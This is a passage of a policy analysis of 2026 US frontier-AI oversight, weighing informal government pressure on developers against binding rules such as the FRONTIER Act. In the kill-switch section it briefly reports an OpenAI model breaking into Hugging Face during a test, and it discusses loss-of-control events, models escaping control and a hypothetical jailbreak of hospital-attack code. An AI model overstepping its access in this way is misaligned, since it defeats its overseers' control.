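Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the leading developers want a partnership with the White House because it protects their market position and gives them the state's legitimacy. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points to incentives in the framework itself. The benchmark is classified, so a developer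 must come forward to learn whether its model is covered, and early access for chosen partners makes participation a competitive asset. Reddy writes that "the incentives do the coercing", but "coercing" is too strong a word, because missing out on a benefit is different from suffering a penalty.

These motives explain why companies join the framework better than they explain why OpenAI gave up its planned open launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI did so because officials asked it to, whatever it thought would happen if it refused.

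It is harder to conclude that developers need approval, because there is only one clear case. Officials reportedly approved GPT-5.6's early customers and then cleared its broad launch. There is no public example of officials refusing a release outright. The Foundation for American Innovation complains that nobody knows what a company must do to get approval, and suspects that the administration doesn't know either. This uncertainty makes officials' decisions more arbitrary, but it also makes the process less like a licensing system, which normally has an application, a standard and a decision.

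The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) is more favourable to the order. On the day of the signing, Kristian Stout, the centre's director of innovation policy, praised the order for keeping early engagement voluntary but warned that a review with classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later". Stout drew a comparison with the 1990s, when the government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access, and restricted exports of encryption. In Stout's view, rules that began as security measures can end up protecting incumbents and slowing innovation before anyone admits it.

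Stout also feared that officials might one day use the review to pressure developers over lawful content. The Center for American Progress shares this concern, though neither has evidence that this has happened.

So GPT-5.6 went through something very close to licensing, and the developer of a similarly capable model would be taking a real risk by ignoring a government request. The evidence for a standing system that covers every frontier model is much weaker.

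### How courts separate persuasion from coercion

Officials often pressure private companies to do things that the officials cannot or would rather not order. Americans call this jawboning. *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (Lakier 2026) gives the example of President Kennedy, whose critics accused him of using the threat of antitrust investigations and lost Pentagon contracts to stop steel companies from raising prices. Much informal pressure is legal, but the First Amendment limits its use to suppress speech.

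The leading case began in Rhode Island, which created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth in 1956. The commission could not ban books or punish anyone, but it sent distributors notices listing publications it considered objectionable for readers under 18. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 of them. In a typical notice, the commission asked for Silverstein's "cooperation" and mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions. It also told him that the police had the list, and an officer usually visited soon afterwards to find out what he had done. Silverstein stopped selling the listed titles and returned unsold copies, and four publishers sued.

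In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), Rhode Island argued that its commission only gave advice when it told distributors which books it found objectionable. The Supreme Court accepted that Silverstein, a book distributor, would have broken no law by refusing to comply. But it held that his compliance "was not voluntary", because people do not lightly disregard a thinly veiled threat of prosecution. A company's legal freedom to refuse therefore does not settle whether it complied voluntarily, and neither does the White House's statement that developers need no permission.

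In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association (NRA) proceed with its lawsuit against Maria Vullo, who ran the New York department that regulates insurers. According to the NRA, Vullo told executives at Lloyd's of London that the department would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Under the court's opinion, which FindLaw (2024) reproduces, a plaintiff must identify conduct that someone could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of adverse government action. The official must also have acted in order to punish or suppress speech. An offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them.

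Lower courts usually look at four factors: the official's wording and tone, the official's regulatory power, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. No single factor is decisive.

Courts have disagreed about how much pressure is too much. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, looked for threats that "overwhelm the private party". Lakier argues that *Vullo* rejected this standard and that officials may never deliberately use threats or promises to get around the First Amendment, however small the threat and whether or not it works. Lakier admits that lower courts may miss this, because the Supreme Court did not expressly disavow the earlier decisions.

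### The coercion test and the 2026 requests

Two requests in 2026 had no legal order behind them, the one about GPT-5.6 and the one about British testers.

| Factor | GPT-5.6, June | British testers, September |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | OpenAI called it a request; nobody has published the text | A senior official called it a "policy"; nobody has published the text |
| Regulatory power | The two White House offices that asked cannot impose export controls, but the Commerce Secretary joined the talks | The White House office that asked cannot impose export controls, but Commerce can |
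| Perceived threat | Altman called the limit "bad news"; OpenAI said complying was the best path to a broad release | Anthropic appears to have complied; neither company explained its reasons |
| Mention of consequences | No public evidence | None in the request as reported, but Kessler had publicly linked restrictions to non-cooperation |

A court could plausibly find the GPT-5.6 request coercive, since coercion does not require an explicit threat. The White House offices had no power to punish OpenAI, but the Supreme Court found coercion in Bantam Books v. Sullivan even though Rhode Island's commission could not prosecute Silverstein. Howard Lutnick, who discussed the release with Altman two days before the preview, had signed the directive against Anthropic less than two weeks earlier. But the evidence would be circumstantial unless someone produced the request itself or testified about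 the calls.

The purpose of the request is the bigger obstacle to a First Amendment claim. Officials wanted to keep a hacking tool from attackers, and there is no sign that they objected to anything people might write with GPT-5.6. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in a separate opinion in *Vullo* that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, and that a plaintiff must also show how it violated someone's freedom of speech. The request therefore looks more like Kennedy's pressure on the steel companies than like the Rhode Island blacklist. OpenAI's compliance could have been involuntary without any violation of the First Amendment.

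A user of the model might have a better claim than OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, discusses a lawsuit that asked a court to cut one person off from ChatGPT. The blog argues that OpenAI may choose to drop a user, but that a court order forcing it to do so would raise First Amendment issues, because people use ChatGPT to create speech. If so, a customer shut out of GPT-5.6 would have to prove that the government, not OpenAI, had made the decision.

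In *Bantam Books* the publishers sued, and the justices noted that a distributor who loses a few titles has little reason to go to court. OpenAI likewise had little reason to sue over a 13-day delay, and a customer's case would barely have started before general release ended the dispute.

Jackson suggested that retaliation law may fit better when officials pressure a business that is not a publisher. Anthropic uses that theory against the Pentagon, and might have used it against Commerce by arguing that the export directive punished its public criticism of the government. It would have had to show that its speech caused the directive, which would have been difficult given the jailbreak report and the NSA's earlier concerns.

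A plaintiff who wins on the principle may not receive damages either. SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's second petition in February 2026. The petition concerned qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless the law they broke was already clearly established.

### When does it pay to comply?

A company may find it worthwhile to comply even if punishment for refusing is uncertain. In this illustrative example, which does not try to reconstruct OpenAI's reasoning, a developer considers only the days it would lose. If it complies, it faces a 13-day delay, the length of the GPT-5.6 preview. If it refuses, it launches on time but faces a probability *p* of an 18-day suspension, the length of the controls on Fable 5.

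A developer that refuses then loses 18 × *p* days on average. It loses fewer days by complying if that average is more than 13, so *p* must exceed 13/18, or about 0.72. A developer that thought an order was as likely as not would lose fewer days on average by refusing.

But a day of recall after launch probably costs more than a day of delay before it, because customers have already built products on the model and signed contracts. If it costs three times as much, the average cost of refusal rises to 54 × *p*, and complying costs less than refusing when *p*, the chance of an order, exceeds 13/54, or about 0.24.

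The length of the requested delay matters just as much:

| Delay that officials request | Compliance pays if *p* exceeds (equal costs) | Compliance pays if *p* exceeds (recall costs three times as much) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 13 days | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| 30 days | Never | 0.56 |
| 60 days | Never | Never |

On these assumptions, officials can get a short delay with a weak threat, but a developer would not accept a 60-day delay even to avoid a guaranteed 18-day suspension. Informal pressure would therefore work much better for brief reviews than for long bans.

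The actual choice in June favoured refusal less. When OpenAI agreed to the limited preview, the controls on Fable 5 were still in force and had no end date. A developer that feared a 60-day suspension would comply if it put the probability of suspension above 0.22, even if it valued all days equally. It also could not be sure that its own delay would last only 13 days.

There was little evidence for estimating *p*. Only one refusal was publicly known, and an order followed it. For that single case, Laplace's rule of succession, a rough way to estimate a probability from very few cases, gives two-thirds. That is just below the 0.72 threshold and far above the 0.24 one. But OpenAI's risk was probably lower, because it had better relations with the administration and no rival was known to have reported a serious jailbreak of GPT-5.6.

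Officials may restrict a model even if its developer complied, so the developer's decision depends on how much refusing would add to the risk of restriction. If Commerce is just as likely to issue an order whether or not the developer complies, complying offers no protection, and even a high risk of an order is no reason to accept a delay.

The calculation also leaves out benefits of complying, such as goodwill and useful test results. A company that wanted the delay anyway would comply even if *p* were zero.

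### Hard cases

A practical test is whether a company can refuse a request and expect officials to treat it no worse. Anthropic's experience in June suggests, but does not prove, that Anthropic could not, and other cases are harder to judge.

#### A refusal that has no consequences

There is no public example of a developer refusing to limit a release and facing no consequences. The nearest cases concern testing and safety commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks list six signatories of the September accord, and Microsoft is not among them. Meta and Nvidia have no announced testing agreement with CAISI. Nobody has reported a penalty for any of the three companies. This suggests that the testing agreements and the accord are more voluntary than requests about releases, although officials may never have asked these companies to join.

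If the next developer refused a request and officials did nothing, other developers would lower their estimate of *p*, and some would start refusing too. De facto licensing depends on what companies expect, so a few tolerated refusals could end it without any change in the law. A single refusal would be weaker evidence, because officials might have decided that the model was not dangerous enough to fight over. Officials who threatened a developer could still have violated the First Amendment, on Lakier's reading of *Vullo*, even if the threat failed.

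#### Compliance before anyone asks

A developer that expects a government request may limit its model before receiving one. Courts could do little about this, because they need some official conduct to judge. Yet this would be the most effective form of informal control, since officials would get what they wanted without leaving any evidence.

Outsiders cannot easily tell government pressure from a company's own caution, as with Google's restricted launch of Gemini 4 Argon. The company's earlier plans are a useful clue. OpenAI said it had intended an open launch of GPT-5.6, whereas there is no sign that Google abandoned a broader release. Who decides when the restriction ends also matters. OpenAI waited for the administration to clear GPT-5.6, but no comparable decision about Argon is public.

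#### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). There is no sign that the government ordered or requested the pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's recent safety steps as voluntary and unilateral, and proposes legislation along the same lines.

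Amodei said Anthropic paused releases because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause has delayed some launches and will last until the classifiers improve. Some coverage confuses it with a separate six-week delay in training, which Lotz (2026) covers in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. For example, Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applies the six weeks to a model's release, but Amodei gives no end date for the release pause in the passage Johnson quotes.

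This is the best recent example of a restriction that a developer chose for itself. Anthropic set the standard and has announced no role for officials in deciding when its models meet that standard. It also kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, before the government had restricted any model. A frontier model's absence from the market is therefore not enough to show that officials held it back.

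The company still faced outside pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic announced the pause amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, and that its shares rose on the news. If investors reward caution, a delay may cost the company much less than it loses in sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts the company, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that outsiders cannot easily see.

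One of those circumstances may be the June deal with Commerce. Releasing a stronger model with classifiers that Anthropic considered inadequate would have given Lutnick a reason to restore the export controls. This does not make the pause involuntary, because Anthropic had good reasons to want better classifiers anyway. The pause will look like the company's decision throughout if Anthropic resumes releases once its own tests are satisfactory, but much more like OpenAI's wait in July if it waits for Commerce to agree.

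## What binding rules require, and how they differ from voluntary engagement

A company subject to a binding rule needs to know whom it covers, what triggers the duty, who decides, how long each step may take, what becomes public, how to appeal, and what the penalties are for a breach. The June letter about Fable 5 settled a few of these points, and only for Anthropic. It named two models and threatened penalties, but it had no end date, and other developers could not tell from it what would trigger the next letter.

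Binding rules for frontier models already apply in California and the European Union, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. They mostly require disclosure, and none requires a developer to give government testers a model before each release. CAISI's voluntary agreements therefore give US officials earlier access than any of these laws would.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. When they launch a model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments.

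Under California's law, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It also includes expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but not help for a human hacker writing an attack. The law therefore largely excludes the danger that most worried officials about Fable 5.

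Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A jailbreak that has hurt nobody does not count as a critical safety incident. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which a company would contest in court. California does not approve models, so there is no refusal to appeal.

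New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill that would have banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to SB 53, and the amended law no longer includes the ban. As under SB 53, developers must publish frameworks, but New York requires them to report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the law gives officials information about a model but no right to test it before release.

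*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Anthropic likewise wrote, when it endorsed SB 53, that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. For those companies, the law changes fairly little day to day but makes their promises harder to abandon. A developer can leave its CAISI agreement without penalty, but California can fine a large developer that ignores its published framework.

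### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the EU threshold, or of learning that it will. The deadline can fall during training, so the Commission may learn of a model well before its release.

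The developer then has to test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the systemic risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice adds detail to these duties. Companies that sign it agree to send the Commission a report on a model's risks by the time they put the model on the market. They also accept deadlines for reporting incidents, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

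Unlike the two state laws, the Act lets a government demand access to the model itself. The Commission can require access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code, to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the access power is for investigating particular cases. Developers have no routine duty to submit a model before launch, and they do not need the Commission's approval to launch it.

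Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, ask for a reassessment six months after a designation, and challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

Even with the Act in place, Europeans had to negotiate for early access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, does not enforce the Act, and it got access to Mythos 5 only after months of talks with Anthropic.

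### Biden's reporting duty

The United States briefly had a federal reporting requirement of its own. President Biden's October 2023 Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry and demand information from it. Companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

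Officials could demand the test results but not the model, and the order gave them no power to delay a release. BIS proposed in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly but never finished the rule. The duty ended when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The Center for American Progress describes the demands Biden's order made on AI and cloud companies as small compared with what the Trump administration has assembled. That is fair as a comparison of control over releases. But Biden's order imposed a compulsory duty, while companies can decline to take part under Trump's. The repeal of Biden's order also shows that a duty resting on an executive order is fragile, because the next president can end it with a signature.

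### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LawAI, a legal research group, says Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat willing to override state AI laws, and that Trahan cited Mythos's cyber capabilities as a reason for joining him. They released a first draft in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The version they introduced on 23 July would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date.

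The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three groups, with duties that accumulate:

- Any developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a risk report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
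- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

The verifiers are private organisations, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. They can demand records, staff interviews and access to a developer's systems, and they assess models in internal use as well as those on sale. At least every six months, a verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The government also gets the material behind these reports, but the bill does not require anyone to give CAISI or the NSA a model to test.

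The bill's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same thresholds as California's, 50 people and $1 billion, but it covers help with making a "cyber weapon". It would therefore cover a model that assists human hackers, which California's definition leaves out.

Section 8 of the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary can start with a provisional order of up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government must share the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order.

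A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, each time with a new finding based on current facts. The order must also state what would end it, which the June letter to Anthropic did not do. A developer that defies an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and individuals who do so wilfully face up to 10 years in prison.

These are large improvements on the June letter, but several details favour the government. A court cannot review the evidence for a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. Anthropic's models were under export controls for 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length could begin and end without a judge examining the facts. The bill sets no minimum time for the chance to fix the problem, so an official might argue that 90 minutes was enough. The Secretary must publish final orders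 but not provisional ones. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must apply any testing methods the department has published, which gives the department a reason not to publish any.

The bill would make Section 8 the only way for any official, including the President, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so it could reach an informal request like the one about GPT-5.6. A developer could sue over such an action, but a customer could not. Because the clause applies only when the reason is an imminent catastrophic risk, Commerce could impose export controls again and argue that its reason was foreign military intelligence. A better way to close this gap would be the Center for American Progress's proposal to require disclosure and court review, and possibly allow a congressional override,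 whatever authority officials use.

The bill's sponsors present it as a uniform national standard that spares smaller companies. One of them, Representative Scott Peters, warned that "the window to get AI policy right is closing", according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced and lists no later action as of early September. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

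### The AI Kill Switch Act and the Senate

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would amend the law that governs the Department of Homeland Security and require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test.

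*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a powerful AI model shut down after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that it covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from such a model, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The bill would not give officials a model to examine before release.

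According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the triggers are a loss-of-control event, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The damage threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, but the second trigger applies only after the harm has happened. Loss of control is broader, and Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, defines it as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. That definition fits the Hugging Face incident well. It might also fit an ordinary jailbreak, since no developer intends one, and officials could then use an emergency power for a fault that a new classifier would fix.

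The bill would do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft under negotiation in September that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The next day, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on an AI bill. In 2025 the two senators had proposed requiring developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying an advanced system. That proposal comes much closer to compulsory pre-release access than either House bill.

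In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for legislation that would give the federal government a testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). None of these proposals has become law.

### Anthropic's draft

In June Anthropic published a policy framework calling for governments to have the power to stop dangerous releases, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, which included only a very narrow version of that power.

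*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the conditions for blocking a model. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It must also come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one.

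According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to independent evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would presumably consider that anyway, since it would be the government's whole case, but the instruction is lopsided.

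The draft also provides for outside evaluators, who would have to tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, they would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Commerce could never set standards for the evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois measure, SB 315, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

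Hashim thinks the draft arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The draft would slow officials down, because Commerce would first have to win in court, whereas in June it restricted two models within hours. The legal comparison is less clear, because nobody has established that the June letter was valid. In an emergency, a narrow power that courts will uphold may be more useful than a broad one that a judge might strike down. The FRONTIER Act, however, would give Commerce firm legal authority without making it wait for a judge.

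Hashim and Zvi Mowshowitz both read the draft as the work of a company that fears its own government. That fear is reasonable given how Commerce and the Pentagon treated Anthropic, and a requirement to convince a judge would protect other developers too. But the fear seems a weaker reason for letting evaluators certify themselves. Hashim does prefer the draft's provisions to the FRONTIER Act's on company security, containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research.

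An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

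### The rules side by side

The table compares the two instruments the government used in June with the main federal bill and the laws in force or about to take effect.

| Part | Executive Order 14409 | Is-informed letter | California and New York | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers that volunteer | The company that receives it | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, mainly those with over $500 million in revenue | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger ones |
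| What is the trigger? | A model above the classified cyber threshold | A risk that BIS identifies under export law | A new model or a safety incident | Reaching the threshold, or a serious incident | A new model, a safety incident or an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who decides? | The NSA director on the threshold, the developer on taking part | BIS | The developer, subject to state enforcement | The European Commission | Verifiers on safeguards, the Commerce Secretary on suspension |
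| What are the time limits? | Up to 30 days of access | None | Incident reports within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | Notification within two weeks | Incident reports within 72 hours; orders last up to 45 days, then 90, renewable |
| What becomes public? | Nothing required | Nothing required | Safety frameworks and model reports | A list of models with systemic risk | Frameworks, reports and final orders, with redactions |
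| How can a company appeal? | No procedure | Very limited court review | In court, against a penalty | To the Commission, then the EU's courts | A hearing, then court review of a final order |
| What does a breach cost? | No legal penalty | Civil fines, and prison for wilful violations | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeats in New York | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an order, and possibly prison |

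The executive order is the only one of these designed to give government testers access to an unreleased model, and the only one a developer can ignore without breaking the law.

### One model under three instruments

Suppose that a very large American developer builds a model that exceeds the NSA's classified cyber threshold. The developer releases the model to trusted partners, then to the public a month later. Two weeks after the public release, a security firm finds a prompt that gets the model to write working attacks on hospital software. Officials learn of this on day 0. Suppose also that the FRONTIER Act has been law long enough for all its duties to apply.

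| Stage | Executive Order 14409 | Is-informed letter | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the partners get the model | Government testing for up to 30 days, if the developer offers it | No duty | A verifier is already assessing the developer's safeguards |
| When the partners get it | No further duty | No duty | Commerce receives the developer's risk report |
| Day 0 | Officials can ask for a repair or a withdrawal | BIS can bar all foreign nationals immediately | Commerce can demand a repair, or suspend the model at once if it explains the urgency in writing |
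| Day 3 | No procedure | No right to a hearing | The developer requests a hearing |
| Day 33 | No deadline | No deadline | Last day for Commerce's decision; if it issues a final order, the developer can go to court |
| Day 123 | No deadline | No deadline | A final order issued on day 33 lapses unless Commerce renews it |

Under the executive order, the testers might have found the bypass before any customer had the model. If they missed it, the order gives officials no further power, and the developer decides whether to withdraw the model or repair it while it stays on sale. A careful company would probably act within hours, but if a careless one left the model as it was, officials would need another law to intervene.

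The letter works fastest, but it restricts access based on users' nationality rather than the danger they pose. HSF Kramer notes that since the June letter, Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data. A developer with that data could comply with the next letter and still serve Americans, including any who were using the bypass.

The result under the FRONTIER Act depends on how serious the bypass is. The bypass would not count as a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt, stolen the model or lost control of it, so the developer would not have to report it within 72 hours. A verifier that judged the danger imminent and catastrophic would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict the dangerous part, for example by barring security work for customers whose identity the developer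 had not checked, and leave the model available for everything else.

If the attacks used flaws that hospitals had already repaired, the Secretary could not plausibly find a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the model would stay on sale. The Amazon bypass, as Anthropic described it, would not have met this threshold either. But a developer might not be able to rely on Anthropic's main defence, that other AI models could do the same, because the bill's exclusion for information available elsewhere does not apply when the other source is a general-purpose AI model. The developer could reply that another clause limits the definition to help that is "not publicly available", and a court would have to reconcile the two clauses.

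The other two proposals would lead to different results. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would probably stay on sale until Commerce convinced a judge. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could order a shutdown if it concluded that the model had taken a risky action its developer did not intend.

### The case for a statute

Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a voluntary system cannot bind an unwilling developer, such as a reckless company, one controlled by a foreign adversary, or one that cooperates today but changes its mind later. The article contends that the May draft of Trump's order was voluntary too, which contradicts BOL News's account.

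The argument is stronger for American companies than for foreign ones, because a fine has little effect on a developer in China with no American assets.

The same article gives a practical reason to start with cyber capabilities. Testing whether a model can exploit a flaw is fairly easy because the attack either works or doesn't, while tests for help with bioweapons are much more disputed. This would make the classified benchmark a reasonable trigger for a legal duty, although such a trigger would not have settled the June dispute, which was about safeguards.

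A statute should also make treatment more equal. The FRONTIER Act's routine duties depend on computing power, revenue and spending, not on a company's relations with the White House. Its emergency orders still single out one developer, and the Commerce Secretary, who signed the June letter, issues them. A hostile Secretary could target a disfavoured company under either system. Under the bill, however, the Secretary would have to give written reasons, notify Congress within three days and eventually defend a final order in court, where a judge could compare the treatment of similar models.

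Predictability is the benefit developers themselves ask for, but a law would not provide it automatically. The FRONTIER Act defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether they do. Developers would get most of their certainty from the regulations that follow, which the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write.

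### The case for staying voluntary

The best objection to a statute is that AI changes faster than Congress can update the law. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may cover today's frontier models, but developers keep getting the same abilities from less computing power. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, so in a few years a model with Mythos-level cyber skills could fall below it and be exempt from every duty in the bill. The executive order avoids this problem because its coverage depends on what a model can do.

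Congress can still write a flexible law by using a capability test as a second trigger and letting an agency adjust both triggers. The FRONTIER Act already requires a yearly review of the rules for safety frameworks. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would freeze its standards. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, argues that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

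The government may also lack the people to run a mandatory system. CISA has shrunk, and Commerce has no Under Secretary for AI Security. The FRONTIER Act would give most of the work to private verifiers, but they would take time to appear. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have up to a year after the first suitable verifier was licensed to hire one, so the first required assessment could come well over a year after the law passed. Voluntary testing needs to continue at least until then. A staff shortage is a poor reason to keep testing voluntary permanently, because the executive order also depends on government experts, and Congress is more likely to fund staff whose work the law requires.

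Capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulation, is a risk under both binding rules and voluntary frameworks. The companies that a law would cover have the resources to help write it, as Anthropic tried to do, and the state laws that passed mostly require what leading developers were already doing. A voluntary framework is not much safer, because the White House showed its August framework only to a handful of large companies.

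The FRONTIER Act deals with one form of capture better than Anthropic's draft, because Commerce could revoke the licence of a verifier that was too lenient. But each developer would still choose its own verifier, which would have a reason to be lenient in order to keep a client worth billions. Congress could remove that incentive by having Commerce assign the verifiers and pay them from fees on developers. The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registration.
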